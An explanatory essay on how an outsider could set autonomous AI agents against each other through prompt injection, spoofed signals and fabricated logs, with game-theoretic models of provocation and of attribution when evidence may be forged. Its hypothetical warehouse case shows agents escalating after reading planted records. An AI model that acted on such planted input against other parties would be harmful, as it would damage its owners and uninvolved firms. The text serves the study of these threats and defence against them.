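# Third-party manipulation that drives autonomous agents into conflict with each other

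## What it means for an outsider to set AI agents against each other

Third-party provocation is an outsider's attempt to make two or more parties harm each other. The parties may be people, companies or states (strategists call the version between states catalytic war), and they may now also be AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of agents that deal with one another to negotiate trades on market platforms, schedule appointments between their users, or coordinate a network's response to a cyberattack. An outsider (the provocateur) who misleads such agents about each other might start a fight without taking part in it.

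Suppose two firms ship goods through the same warehouse, and each has an AI agent that books loading slots through a shared online service. One night an outsider plants false records in the service's log. Firm A's agent reads that firm B's agent has cancelled a dozen of A's bookings, and B's agent reads the reverse. A's agent reacts by taking slots that B needs. B's agent, which has now really lost slots, takes some back and reports A's account for abuse. A's agent does the same to B, and the service suspends both accounts. By morning trucks from both firms are waiting outside, and neither firm has gained anything.

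What happened between the two agents is escalation, a sequence in which each side answers the other with more harmful action. Both agents also did some attribution, which is the process of deciding who is responsible for an act, and with what confidence. They did it badly, by reading a name off a log. The outsider's part was a false flag: an operation made to look like the work of someone else. (To say that an agent "believes" a record means here only that it goes on to act as if the record were true.)

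In the story, nobody had cancelled anything, so each agent had a false alarm, meaning it perceived an attack that hadn't happened. If the outsider had really cancelled A's bookings and left B's name on the cancellations, A would have been right about the attack but wrong about who did it, which is misidentification. A third error, detection failure, is missing an attack that did happen. Preventing false alarms can cause detection failures, because an agent that never reacts to anything can't be provoked but also won't stop anyone from stealing from it.

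### What the false input corrupts

A provocateur can corrupt an agent's instructions, its view of who did something, or its view of what happened.

Injected input is text or data planted where an agent will read it and written to act as an instruction. Most of the security literature calls this prompt injection. It works because an agent built on a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, which, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put it, blurs the line between code and data. An agent can follow a planted order to act against a rival even if it has no opinion of that rival.

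A spoofed signal is a message or measurement that falsely appears to come from a particular source or event. It mostly misleads the agent about who did something, as when real cancellations are made under B's name. Agents currently have limited means of checking this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that most deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service account, so a log may not show which agent acted, or whether an agent acted at all.

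Synthetic evidence means fabricated records, images, recordings or documents, such as the warehouse log, offered as proof of something that did not happen. It overlaps with signal spoofing, since a false radar return also misstates what happened, but the distinction is useful because defences against one kind of false input may not work against another. For example, a filter that looks for hidden commands will miss a false record that contains none. Digital signatures and tamper-evident logs help to show where data came from, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress that these tools do not show whether the data were true when they entered the system.

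Security taxonomies draw some of the same distinctions. Microsoft (2026), in an update to its list of failure modes in agentic systems, separates hidden instructions in what an agent sees on a screen from "session context contamination", where an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any one step. A Google DeepMind taxonomy, as summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, sorts attacks into six classes by target, including hidden instructions aimed at an agent's perception, authoritative-sounding content aimed at its reasoning, poisoned documents aimed at its memory, and falsified data spread over several sources and aimed at whole networks of agents. Sorting by target makes sense for someone protecting one agent, but it leaves open whom the deceived agent blames afterwards, which is what brings it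 into conflict with another agent.

### Cases that look similar

Agents can come into conflict without any outsider. Anthropic has run an experiment in which agents clashed because their tasks were incompatible. Even very simple software can do this. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, one way harms differ is in their "directness", meaning whether the harm comes from a deliberate hostile act or emerges from the interaction with no attacker present. An investigator who finds two agents in conflict may not be able to tell from the conflict alone whether an attacker caused it, and a spontaneous conflict needs no elaborate explanation.

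An outsider may instead take over one agent and use it to attack another. If B blames A's agent, B is right only in that A's agent carried out the attack. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for supervising agents in commercial use, lists two separate adversaries: the source of hostile content, who controls what the agent reads but does not directly control the agent, and the compromised or hostile agent itself. Injected input is hard to place in either category, because a planted order that works completely is hard to tell from a brief takeover. The outsider's aim is probably a better test. Someone who hijacks A's agent to attack B wants to harm B, while a provocateur wants A and B to harm each other. Someone who hijacks A's agent so that B will retaliate is doing both.

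The third lookalike is the party that stages an attack on itself as a pretext. This is a false flag, but no third party is involved, and the side claiming to be the victim already knows the truth. Better evidence will therefore not calm it down, though it might well have calmed A's agent.

### Where it fits among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of failures among AI agents. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether anybody wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while *conflict* is the same failure among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation that other people do not want, such as sellers' software jointly keeping prices up.

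Their definition of conflict covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where the agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is off that frontier if another outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. The warehouse fight qualifies because both firms would have done better had their agents ignored the log. If both agents had worked for one firm with one goal, the same trick would have produced miscoordination. It would involve collusion only if the outsider were secretly working with one of the agents, in which case the outsider would not really be a third party.

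Hammond and colleagues give three main instances of conflict: social dilemmas (where each agent's selfish choice leaves the group worse off), military settings, and coercion and extortion. They don't list conflict started by an outsider, so an account of it has to draw on their risk factors, the mechanisms that lead to failures. They name seven: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Three of these matter most for third-party provocation.

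An information asymmetry exists when interacting agents hold different information that bears on what they do together. One asymmetry here is that the provocateur knows the log is false. Another, between the two victims, is harder to resolve. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of an honest used-car seller who wants to reveal the car's true condition to a buyer who cannot rely on the seller's word. B's agent is in a similar position because it can truthfully deny the cancellations, but a guilty agent would issue the same denial.

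Destabilising dynamics are the runaway effects that arise when systems adapt to one another. In a feedback loop, each agent's output becomes part of the other's input, which can damp a disturbance or amplify it. Amplification is worse when agents are fast, because they can go through many rounds before a human overseer reacts.

Multi-agent security concerns attacks that exploit the interaction of many agents, including false flags. Hammond and colleagues write that "authentication challenges can facilitate false flag attacks", and that the difficulty of assigning responsibility in a diffuse network of different agents slows defence and recovery. They add that cooperation depends on detecting hostile acts, so as to avoid or punish whoever commits them, and they point to work on "illusory" attacks, which a victim cannot detect from its own observations alone.

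In one sketch of how the factors might link up, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a lack of trust or an inability to make binding commitments keeps it from ending. This sequence can begin without anyone planning it, but a provocateur starts it deliberately.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues try to establish multi-agent security as a field. They define a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous AI agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact by communicating or by changing a shared environment. Multi-agent security is the study of threats that arise or grow through those interactions, along with the defences, the trade-offs between security and performance, and the people and institutions involved. Their central claim is that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues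 (2026) provide some experimental support in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, where groups of agents were more vulnerable than a single agent in most of the arrangements they tried. But the attacker in their experiments was a malicious user giving harmful tasks to one team of agents, not someone trying to turn two owners' agents against each other.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further than the earlier report does on detection and attribution. They argue that some attacks become visible only when someone combines signals from across the whole system, and that others stay hidden even from an observer who sees every message. Tracing harm to its source gets harder each time one agent delegates to another, and they call it "structurally impossible" without traceable identifiers for agents. Unusual behaviour can justify suspicion, but correlation does not establish responsibility.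 They warn that a careless attribution system will label harmless agents as malicious, when the real cause may be a design fault or a change in conditions. An agent that must treat every partner as a possible traitor may also find that its best choice is not to cooperate at all, which might satisfy a provocateur even if no fight follows.

On false flags, though, the two works count as roughly one source. Christian Schroeder de Witt is an author of both, each gives the subject about a sentence, and both cite the same 2020 paper by Skopik and Pahi on ordinary cyberattacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say openly that they are describing threats that the structure of these systems allows but that few people have yet seen in practice.

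### The links that must hold

For the warehouse fight to happen, six things had to go the provocateur's way, and the evidence on them comes from quite different places.

1. **The false input arrives.** It has to reach something that an agent reads and uses. Experiments that plant false content in front of AI agents bear on this, as does the record of deployed automated systems that took in bad signals.
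2. **The agent believes it.** The same experiments are the main evidence. Game theory adds the question of how much weight a sensible party should give to evidence that somebody may have forged.
3. **The agent blames the other agent.** An agent can accept that its bookings have vanished and still suspect a software fault. Documented false flags in cyberattacks show how often planted clues have misled people, and the practice of attribution shows what investigators do about them.
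4. **The response is harmful.** The agent could ask for an explanation, call a human or do nothing. Experiments on how AI agents treat rivals are the closest evidence.
5. **The other side answers in kind.** By now the evidence is no longer false, because B's agent has a true record of an attack by A's. Whether it retaliates depends partly on whether the two sides' actions are strategic complements, a situation in which one side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other. That is a matter for game theory, and the history of crises between states bears on it as well.
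6. **Nobody corrects the error in time.** War scenarios, halted markets and the pace of real attribution work all bear on how long a correction takes, which then has to be set against how fast the agents act.

Injected input can skip the second and third links for the agent that attacks first, because that agent can obey a planted order without believing anything about the other agent or blaming it. The other links still apply.

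A high success rate at one link is weak evidence about the whole chain. If, hypothetically, each of the six links held 80% of the time when the earlier ones had held, all six would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). Nobody has measured the real rates end to end. Repeated attempts would raise the chance of success. At the same hypothetical rates, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, because a failed one may put both agents, or their owners, on guard.

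## Game theory of provocation by a third party

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a single false report can keep two otherwise cooperative parties fighting indefinitely. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. Players who expect to meet again can still do well by cooperating, as long as each has reason to think the other will answer defection with defection.

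The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in round 2 player A receives a false report that B has defected.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate (A reads "defect") | 3 | 3 |
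| 3 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the players take turns punishing each other, even without further deception, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) points out that a second error of the same kind makes both players defect for good, which at these payoffs means 1 point a round. If the second error is instead to mistake a defection for cooperation, the feud ends. Tit-for-tat did well in a noisy tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s because random errors of this helpful kind kept interrupting the feuds, but a provocateur has no reason to cause them.

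Tit-for-tat's fragility is typical of strategies of its type. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports simulations of populations of strategies. Among deterministic strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, any error rate above zero eliminated the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. Strategies with some randomness lost the advantage more gradually.

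### Forgiveness and its price

One remedy is generosity. A player using generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but punishes only two-thirds of defections, chosen at random. Each retaliation then provokes another with probability two-thirds, so a false report leads to two retaliations on average before peace returns. That is cheap. But against somebody who really does defect in every round, the generous player averages 0.67 points where tit-for-tat would earn 1, and the aggressor collects 2.33 instead of 1. (These averages follow from the payoffs above.)

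Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player keeps track of who is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. If B defects by accident, it accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and then both players cooperate again. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even better once the others had adapted.

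The errors in that study, however, were mistakes in carrying out a move, which both players can see afterwards. A false report is a mistake of perception, which contrition doesn't repair. B knows that it never defected, so it sees A's punishment as an unprovoked attack. Each player is in good standing by its own records and waits for the other to make amends. Boerlijst et al. and Herrera and Kydd both conclude that two contrite players fall back into the same alternating feud as two tit-for-tat players. For contrition to end the feud in the warehouse example, B's agent would have to accept punishment for cancellations it never made.

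Herrera and Kydd therefore looked for strategies that can end a feud without any agreement about who started it. They ran a computer tournament with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1, in which 10% of cooperative moves came out as defections by accident and players misperceived another 10%. Among their candidates were:

- *tit for two tats*, which retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row;
- *cooperate after mutual punishment*, which retaliates when exploited but offers peace after a round in which both sides defected;
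- *don't look back in anger*, which mixes the two and also offers peace when a player has just gained from one unequal round and then lost from the next.

Two players using "don't look back in anger" averaged 3.89 points a round, compared with 2.17 for two contrite players. The strategy also became the most common in simulated evolution at most combinations of error rates.

In the same tournament, this tolerance left each strategy open to exploitation by some aggressor. Against an opponent that always defected, "don't look back in anger" earned 1.67 points and the opponent earned 3.18. "Cooperate after mutual punishment" did worse, with 1.52 points to the opponent's 3.72. Tit for two tats nearly matched the constant defector, with 1.99 points to 2.03, but it never retaliated against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting. That opponent earned 4.28 points, while tit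 for two tats earned 2.93.

Herrera and Kydd also offer a historical case. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Chinese leaders described the protests as a Western plot, while the United States treated the crackdown as the offence and imposed sanctions. Neither side accepted the other's account, but in 1994 the United States stopped tying China's trade status to its human rights record, and cooperation resumed. A single case that they chose to fit the strategy can't show that it works in general, but it does show that two powers can stop punishing each other without settling who was to blame.

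Errors in these tournaments occur at random, whereas a provocateur can choose when to plant false reports and keep planting them for as long as they work. The scores are therefore a better measure of how strategies handle random errors than of how they handle deliberate provocation.

### A provocation that deceives nobody

The feuds above start with a mistake. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows that a third party can also start a conflict without causing any mistake, even when both victims know who the provocateur is and what the provocateur wants.

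One political example is the attack on Mumbai in November 2008. Indian officials distinguished between Pakistan's civilian government, which they did not believe was involved, and Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, but tension between the two countries still rose.

The model has two decision makers, A and B, who each choose once, at the same time, between a hawkish (aggressive) action and a dovish (peaceful) one. The table gives a decision maker's payoff for each combination of actions.

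| | Other side hawkish | Other side dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **Dovish** | −d | 0 |

Here c is a player's own cost of being aggressive, d is the loss from being peaceful when the opponent is aggressive, and μ is the gain from being aggressive when the opponent is peaceful. Both d and μ are positive, so each player always wants the other to be peaceful. Everyone knows d and μ, but each player's c is private and drawn independently from the same known distribution.

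Suppose a player thinks the other side will be hawkish with probability p. Being hawkish pays μ(1 − p) − c on average, and being dovish pays −pd. The difference is μ − c + (d − μ)p, so the player should be hawkish if its cost is no higher than

μ + (d − μ)p.

If d is larger than μ, the cutoff rises as p rises, so fear of a more threatening opponent makes a player more aggressive, and the two sides' actions are strategic complements. If μ is larger, the cutoff falls as p rises, so a player backs down from a more threatening opponent, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

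With strategic complements, a player whose cost is below μ is hawkish whatever the other side does, and one whose cost is above d is always dovish. Players in between are moderates, who prefer to match the other side. Fear of the committed hawks makes the toughest moderates hawkish, which frightens slightly milder ones into being hawkish too, and so on. Likewise, the committed doves reassure the mildest moderates, who become dovish and so reassure slightly tougher ones. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if there is enough uncertainty about costs, these two processes meet at a single cutoff, so the game without a provocateur has exactly one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone).

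The model then adds a third player, the provocateur, who wants A to be aggressive but, like A, wants B to be dovish. The provocateur knows A's cost but not B's, and can only send a public message before A and B choose. The message doesn't change any player's payoffs, including the provocateur's, and it need not contain any claim that could be true or false.

The message has an effect even though A already knows its own cost and the provocateur's wishes are no secret, because B can learn something from the decision to send it. The message makes B more hawkish, which the provocateur dislikes, so the provocateur sends it only when it will turn A from dovish to hawkish. B can therefore infer from the message that A is about to be hawkish, and unless B is a committed dove, its best response is to be hawkish too. A can follow this reasoning and knows that B will probably attack. For a certain range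 of costs, that is enough to make A hawkish, which makes B's inference correct.

Baliga and Sjöström call the A in this range a "weak moderate". It would have stayed peaceful if left alone, and it attacks only out of fear of B. A committed hawk needs no provocation and a committed dove would ignore one, so in both cases the provocateur stays quiet to avoid alarming B. Provocation is therefore a moderately good sign about A, since it shows that A isn't set on aggression, but it still leads both sides to fight.

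The provocateur's silence also worsens conflict. If B hears nothing, B infers that A is not a weak moderate. Weak moderates are among the peaceful types, so ruling them out raises the odds that A is a hawk. B becomes somewhat more aggressive than it would be without a provocateur, and A, expecting this, does too. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark.

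### A worked example

This example uses Baliga and Sjöström's formulas, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper. If each side's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.2 and d = 0.6, then 20% of players are committed hawks, 40% are committed doves and 40% are moderates.

Without a provocateur, the cutoff x satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.4x, because with these costs the probability that a player is hawkish equals its cutoff. The solution is x = 1/3, so each side is hawkish a third of the time, and both are hawkish in 11.1% of cases.

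When there is a provocateur and it sends the message, B is hawkish unless it is a committed dove, so B's cutoff is 0.6. A therefore faces a 60% chance of aggression, and its own cutoff becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44. After silence, A's cutoff y and B's cutoff x depend on each other. A responds to the probability that B is hawkish, which is x, so y = 0.2 + 0.4x. B knows that A's cost is either below y, in which case A is hawkish, or above 0.44, in which case A is dovish. B therefore puts the chance of a hawkish A at y / (0.56 + y), so x = 0.2 + 0.4y / (0.56 + y). Solving these two equations gives the rest of the table.

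| | A is hawkish if its cost is at most | B is hawkish if its cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Provocateur stays silent | 0.341 | 0.351 |
| Provocateur sends the message | 0.44 | 0.6 |

These values meet the paper's condition for having only one equilibrium in which the message has an effect, and the cutoffs fall in the order its proof requires.

The provocateur sends the message when A's cost is between 0.341 and 0.44, which is only about 10% of the time. The chance that both sides end up hawkish rises from 11.1% to 17.9%. About 6.0 percentage points of that 6.8-point increase come from the cases with a message, and the rest comes from the effect of silence. The chance that both sides stay peaceful falls from 44.4% to 36.3%.

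The provocateur raises both victims' average loss, from 0.144 each to 0.163 for A and 0.191 for B. This fits the paper's general result that every type of A and B would prefer that the provocateur did not exist. Even the most hawkish A, who shares the provocateur's preference for aggression, would prefer this because the provocateur makes B more dangerous.

The provocateur doesn't do especially well either. By the same theorem, it gains only when A's cost is between 0.333 and 0.44, which is about 11% of cases here. In the other cases, A does what it would have done anyway, but B is more aggressive than before. The provocateur can't avoid this by staying silent, because B also draws inferences from silence.

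Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. Even if sending the message takes substantial resources, as a violent attack does, the provocateur will still send it unless the burden is prohibitive. Adding a second provocateur on B's side doesn't necessarily make war more likely, since A can learn something about B from that provocateur's silence and become harder to provoke. The provocateur's knowledge of how A will react matters more. Without it, the provocateur may make B hawkish while A stays peaceful, the outcome it likes least. Baliga and Sjöström find that uninformed provocation is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high.

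### When aggression makes the other side back down

If actions are strategic substitutes, the provocateur has no influence. Any message that makes B more hawkish makes A more dovish, but the provocateur wants A to be more hawkish and B more dovish. The provocateur therefore always sends whichever message alarms B least. Because that message never varies, it carries no information, and A and B act as they would have without it.

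Under these conditions, a pacifist who wants A to be dovish can manipulate the conflict instead, by holding what Baliga and Sjöström interpret as a peace rally in A's country. The rally signals that A will back down, which makes B more aggressive, and A does back down. The pacifist's presence makes every type of A worse off and every type of B better off. Its effect on the likelihood of war is ambiguous.

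Whether a third party can provoke two others in this way depends on how each responds to a threat. In the warehouse, if a slot that B's agent grabs is gone for good, A's agent has a reason to grab first, and the two agents' actions are complements. If the service suspends both accounts whenever both agents grab, and suspension is much worse than losing a few slots, an agent that expects the other to grab should hold back.

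In real conflicts, it is often unclear whether aggression provokes the other side or deters it, and the answer can differ between the two sides. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence increased Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. In the model, provocation still works if there is a small chance that B will back down when A is aggressive, and it becomes more tempting. If the chance is large, A no longer has enough to fear from B, and the argument fails.

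### Why not refuse to respond?

An obvious objection is that victims can choose not to react to a provocation. The historian David Fromkin made this argument about terrorism in *Foreign Affairs* in 1975, telling governments, "You can always refuse to do what they want you to do." According to Parker's *Prevention of Human Rights Violations and Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, Fromkin saw terrorism as an indirect strategy whose success depends entirely on how the victim responds. One of his examples was the Irgun, a Zionist group in British-ruled Palestine. In 1945, Fromkin heard one of its founders explain that attacks on property would make Britain overreact by sending a huge garrison that it could not afford to keep there.

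Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that the two players, A and B, would both be better off if they could jointly ignore the third party's message. Their model has a second equilibrium in which everybody treats the message as noise, so the theory shows only that provocation can work.

However, an agent that refuses alone does worse if it expects the other side to respond. In the worked example, an A with a cost of 0.40 that stays peaceful after the message has a 60% chance of losing 0.6, an average loss of 0.36, while attacking brings an average loss of 0.32. Fromkin's advice was also for a government facing terrorists, which did not have to worry that a second victim would attack it out of fear.

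The remaining option is joint refusal, which Baliga and Sjöström say may fail for two reasons. The first is that the two sides may not trust each other. Each side wants the other to be peaceful whatever it plans to do itself, so a hawk would also appeal for calm. A might therefore reasonably suspect that B's appeal is a trick.

Their other reply is that a leader who doesn't hit back may look weak. Their example is Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis. In the model, they give B a bonus for being hawkish after a provocation. If the bonus is larger than d − μ, and some technical conditions on the distribution of costs hold, the equilibrium in which everybody ignores the message disappears. In that case, no agreement to behave more peacefully after a provocation would be self-sustaining.

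The trust problem probably applies to AI agents from different owners, at least where neither can check what the other intends. The reply about looking weak applies less directly, because a booking agent doesn't stand for election. Its owner might still judge it by how many contested slots it wins, which would have a similar effect.

A party may also respond because it benefits from the conflict. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis, 2025) models a leader who uses a costless message to provoke a rival state into mobilising. Both leaders can gain from this while the first leader's domestic opponents lose, so telling the leaders to ignore provocations would be pointless. The provoker in this model is one of the two adversaries, not a third party.

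### What the model leaves out

The provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model is on A's side and wants A to attack and B to hold back. An outsider who wants A and B to ruin each other would want to send the alarming message whatever A's cost was. B would know this and learn nothing from the message, so by the paper's reasoning about constant messages, it would have no effect. This is an inference from the model, not one of its theorems. If it is right, an outsider known to want a fight for its own sake can't start one with public talk alone, and has to deceive somebody or do actual damage.

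The model also gives each side only one move, so it leaves out retaliation over time, requests for an explanation, and discovery of the error. The repeated prisoner's dilemma includes retaliation, but its errors are random. None of the models above combines a deliberate provocateur with a long relationship between the victims.

Another assumption is that the two sides' costs are independent, so A can't infer anything about B's cost from its own. This might not hold for two agents built on the same language model. Suppose that both have a cost of 0.40 in the worked example and both know it. Mutual peace and mutual aggression are then both stable, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. A public provocation could tip both agents into aggression by giving them the same cue at the same time. Or each could reason that the other is not a hawk, and do nothing. Agents that share a model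 may still have different costs because they work for different owners.

Finally, everybody in the model knows who sent the message. Baliga and Sjöström say in their conclusion that provocateurs are more powerful when their victims can't clearly tell a provocateur's actions from those of a country's leaders. Models of imperfect attribution start from this uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström's example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's account of the Vietnam War. On 28 January 1965, US naval patrols received orders to return to the Tonkin Gulf "with the mission of provoking an attack". The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the top of the US government had approved the mission.

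## Game theory of blame when evidence may be forged

The victim of a cyberattack may not know who attacked it, and somebody may have planted the clues it has. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim in this position.

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. Sometimes one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack, perhaps through a weakness in the defender's network. It then decides whether to attack. The defender receives a signal, which represents everything it can learn about the event, such as where the servers were and how the code was written. A "null" signal means that everything looks normal. After any other signal, the defender may retaliate against whomever it suspects.

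An attacker gains from attacking but loses if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one. A defender that knew who was guilty would always want to retaliate, so the model leaves out the classic worry about nuclear deterrence that a state might not carry out its threat.

The three errors from the warehouse example have exact definitions here. A false alarm is any signal other than null when nobody attacked. In 2018, for example, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. A detection failure is a null signal after an attack. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians suspected bad parts, incompetence or sabotage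 by insiders. Misidentification is possible whenever attacks by two different parties can produce the same signal.

### From a signal to a suspect

For any given signal, Baliga and colleagues calculate the probability that attacker i is guilty as

γ pᵢ πᵢ / [ n π₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ − π₀) ]

where

- γ is the probability that some attacker gets an opportunity;
- n is the number of possible attackers, each equally likely to be the one with the opportunity;
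- pᵢ is the probability that attacker i attacks if it can;
- πᵢ is the probability of this signal if attacker i attacked;
- π₀ is the probability of this signal if nobody attacked;
- Σⱼ means adding up the term that follows for every attacker, including i.

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is n times the chance that i attacks and produces the signal, and the denominator is n times the chance that the signal appears for any reason. The defender retaliates if the result is above 1 − yᵢ, where yᵢ is the benefit of punishing a guilty i and the penalty for punishing an innocent party is 1. For example, if the benefit is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

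This example with two suspects uses illustrative numbers, not the paper's, to show how forgery affects the calculation. Somebody has an opportunity to attack half the time (γ = 0.5). Suspect 1 uses half of its opportunities and suspect 2 uses a tenth. The signal "looks like suspect 1" appears with probability 0.8 if suspect 1 attacked, 0.3 if suspect 2 did, and 0.02 if nobody did. The last column of the table shows what changes if suspect 2 learns to imitate suspect 1 perfectly, which raises the second probability from 0.3 to 0.8.

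| What happened | Times in 10,000 | Of these, "looks like suspect 1" | The same, with perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect 1 attacked | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suspect 2 attacked | 250 | 75 | 200 |
| Nobody attacked | 8,500 | 170 | 170 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,245 | 1,370 |

Without imitation, suspect 1 is guilty with probability 1,000/1,245, or about 80%, given the signal. Suspect 2 is guilty with probability 6%, and the remaining 14% is the chance of a false alarm. With perfect imitation, the probability of guilt is about 73% for suspect 1 and 15% for suspect 2. Suspect 1 remains the more likely culprit because it attacks five times as often as suspect 2, even though the evidence would look the same for either suspect.

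A defender that needs to be 75% sure would stop retaliating against suspect 1 once imitation became possible. One that needs to be only 70% sure would continue, and about 27% of its retaliation would hit an innocent party.

The defender lowers its estimate from 80% to 73% only if it knows that suspect 2 can imitate suspect 1. Baliga and colleagues assume that each side correctly anticipates how often the others attack and what signals those attacks produce, but real investigators have to guess. The agents in the warehouse did worse than guess, because trusting the log amounted to assuming that a false alarm or a forgery was impossible.

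### Cover and imitation

Suppose suspect 1 becomes more aggressive and attacks at 80% of its opportunities. Without imitation, the same signal now points to suspect 1 with 87% confidence, and the belief in suspect 2's guilt falls from 6% to 4%. Suspect 2 has less to fear, so it may attack more. In general, when one attacker in the model becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they usually attack more.

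The attackers' actions are therefore strategic complements, even though no attacker cares what happens to another, because the defender's suspicion connects them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) describes this suspicion as a finite supply, so the more one attacker attracts, the less is left for the rest. For this reason Baliga and colleagues object to the United States' 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on Russia and China. Other countries would feel freer to attack, and their attacks would make Russia and China less suspect.

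In the model, an attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking increases its risk of retaliation. A party that expects blame whatever it does is therefore not deterred by the retaliation it would suffer anyway because of false alarms.

To study false flags, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker, the mimic, pose as any of the others. Other things being equal, the mimic more often imitates parties that are aggressive, easy to copy, or easy to detect and identify when they attack. An easily identified party is useful to imitate because its real attacks are nearly always attributed to it and rarely to anyone else, which makes a signal pointing to it especially convincing.

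Russian operators who posed as North Korean and Iranian hackers fit this prediction, because both countries already had a reputation for cyberattacks. These cases illustrate the prediction but do not test it, since they came to light only because the disguises failed, and nobody knows how many others succeeded.

Frequent imitation may also help the party being imitated. In 2009, researchers traced GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, to computers in China. They said the Chinese government might be responsible, but so might another state operating from inside China to mislead observers. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts help explain why the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks that seem to come from China.

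### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements in a defender's ability to trace attacks reduce the number it suffers. Reducing false alarms always helps. Detecting more attacks helps if the newly detected ones point clearly to the culprit or if the defender remains as good as before at telling suspects apart.

Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, while half the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. An attack that looks Saudi is therefore certainly Saudi. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

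Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. A Saudi-looking attack is now weak evidence of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after one, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel also falls below 75%. In the end both countries attack whenever they can, and Iran detects more attacks than before but retaliates against none of them.

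Failing to detect an attack can be better for deterrence than detecting it and blaming the wrong party. The real attacker goes unpunished either way, but misidentification also casts doubt on every later signal that points to the wrongly blamed party, so that party can attack with less risk of punishment.

Even evidence that identifies the culprit with certainty can lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates for attacks from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing the snippet is now certainly North Korean, but an apparent attack without it now looks more like a false alarm. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of retaliation when the snippet is missing falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. These results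 depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect, and a secret improvement in detection could only help the defender.

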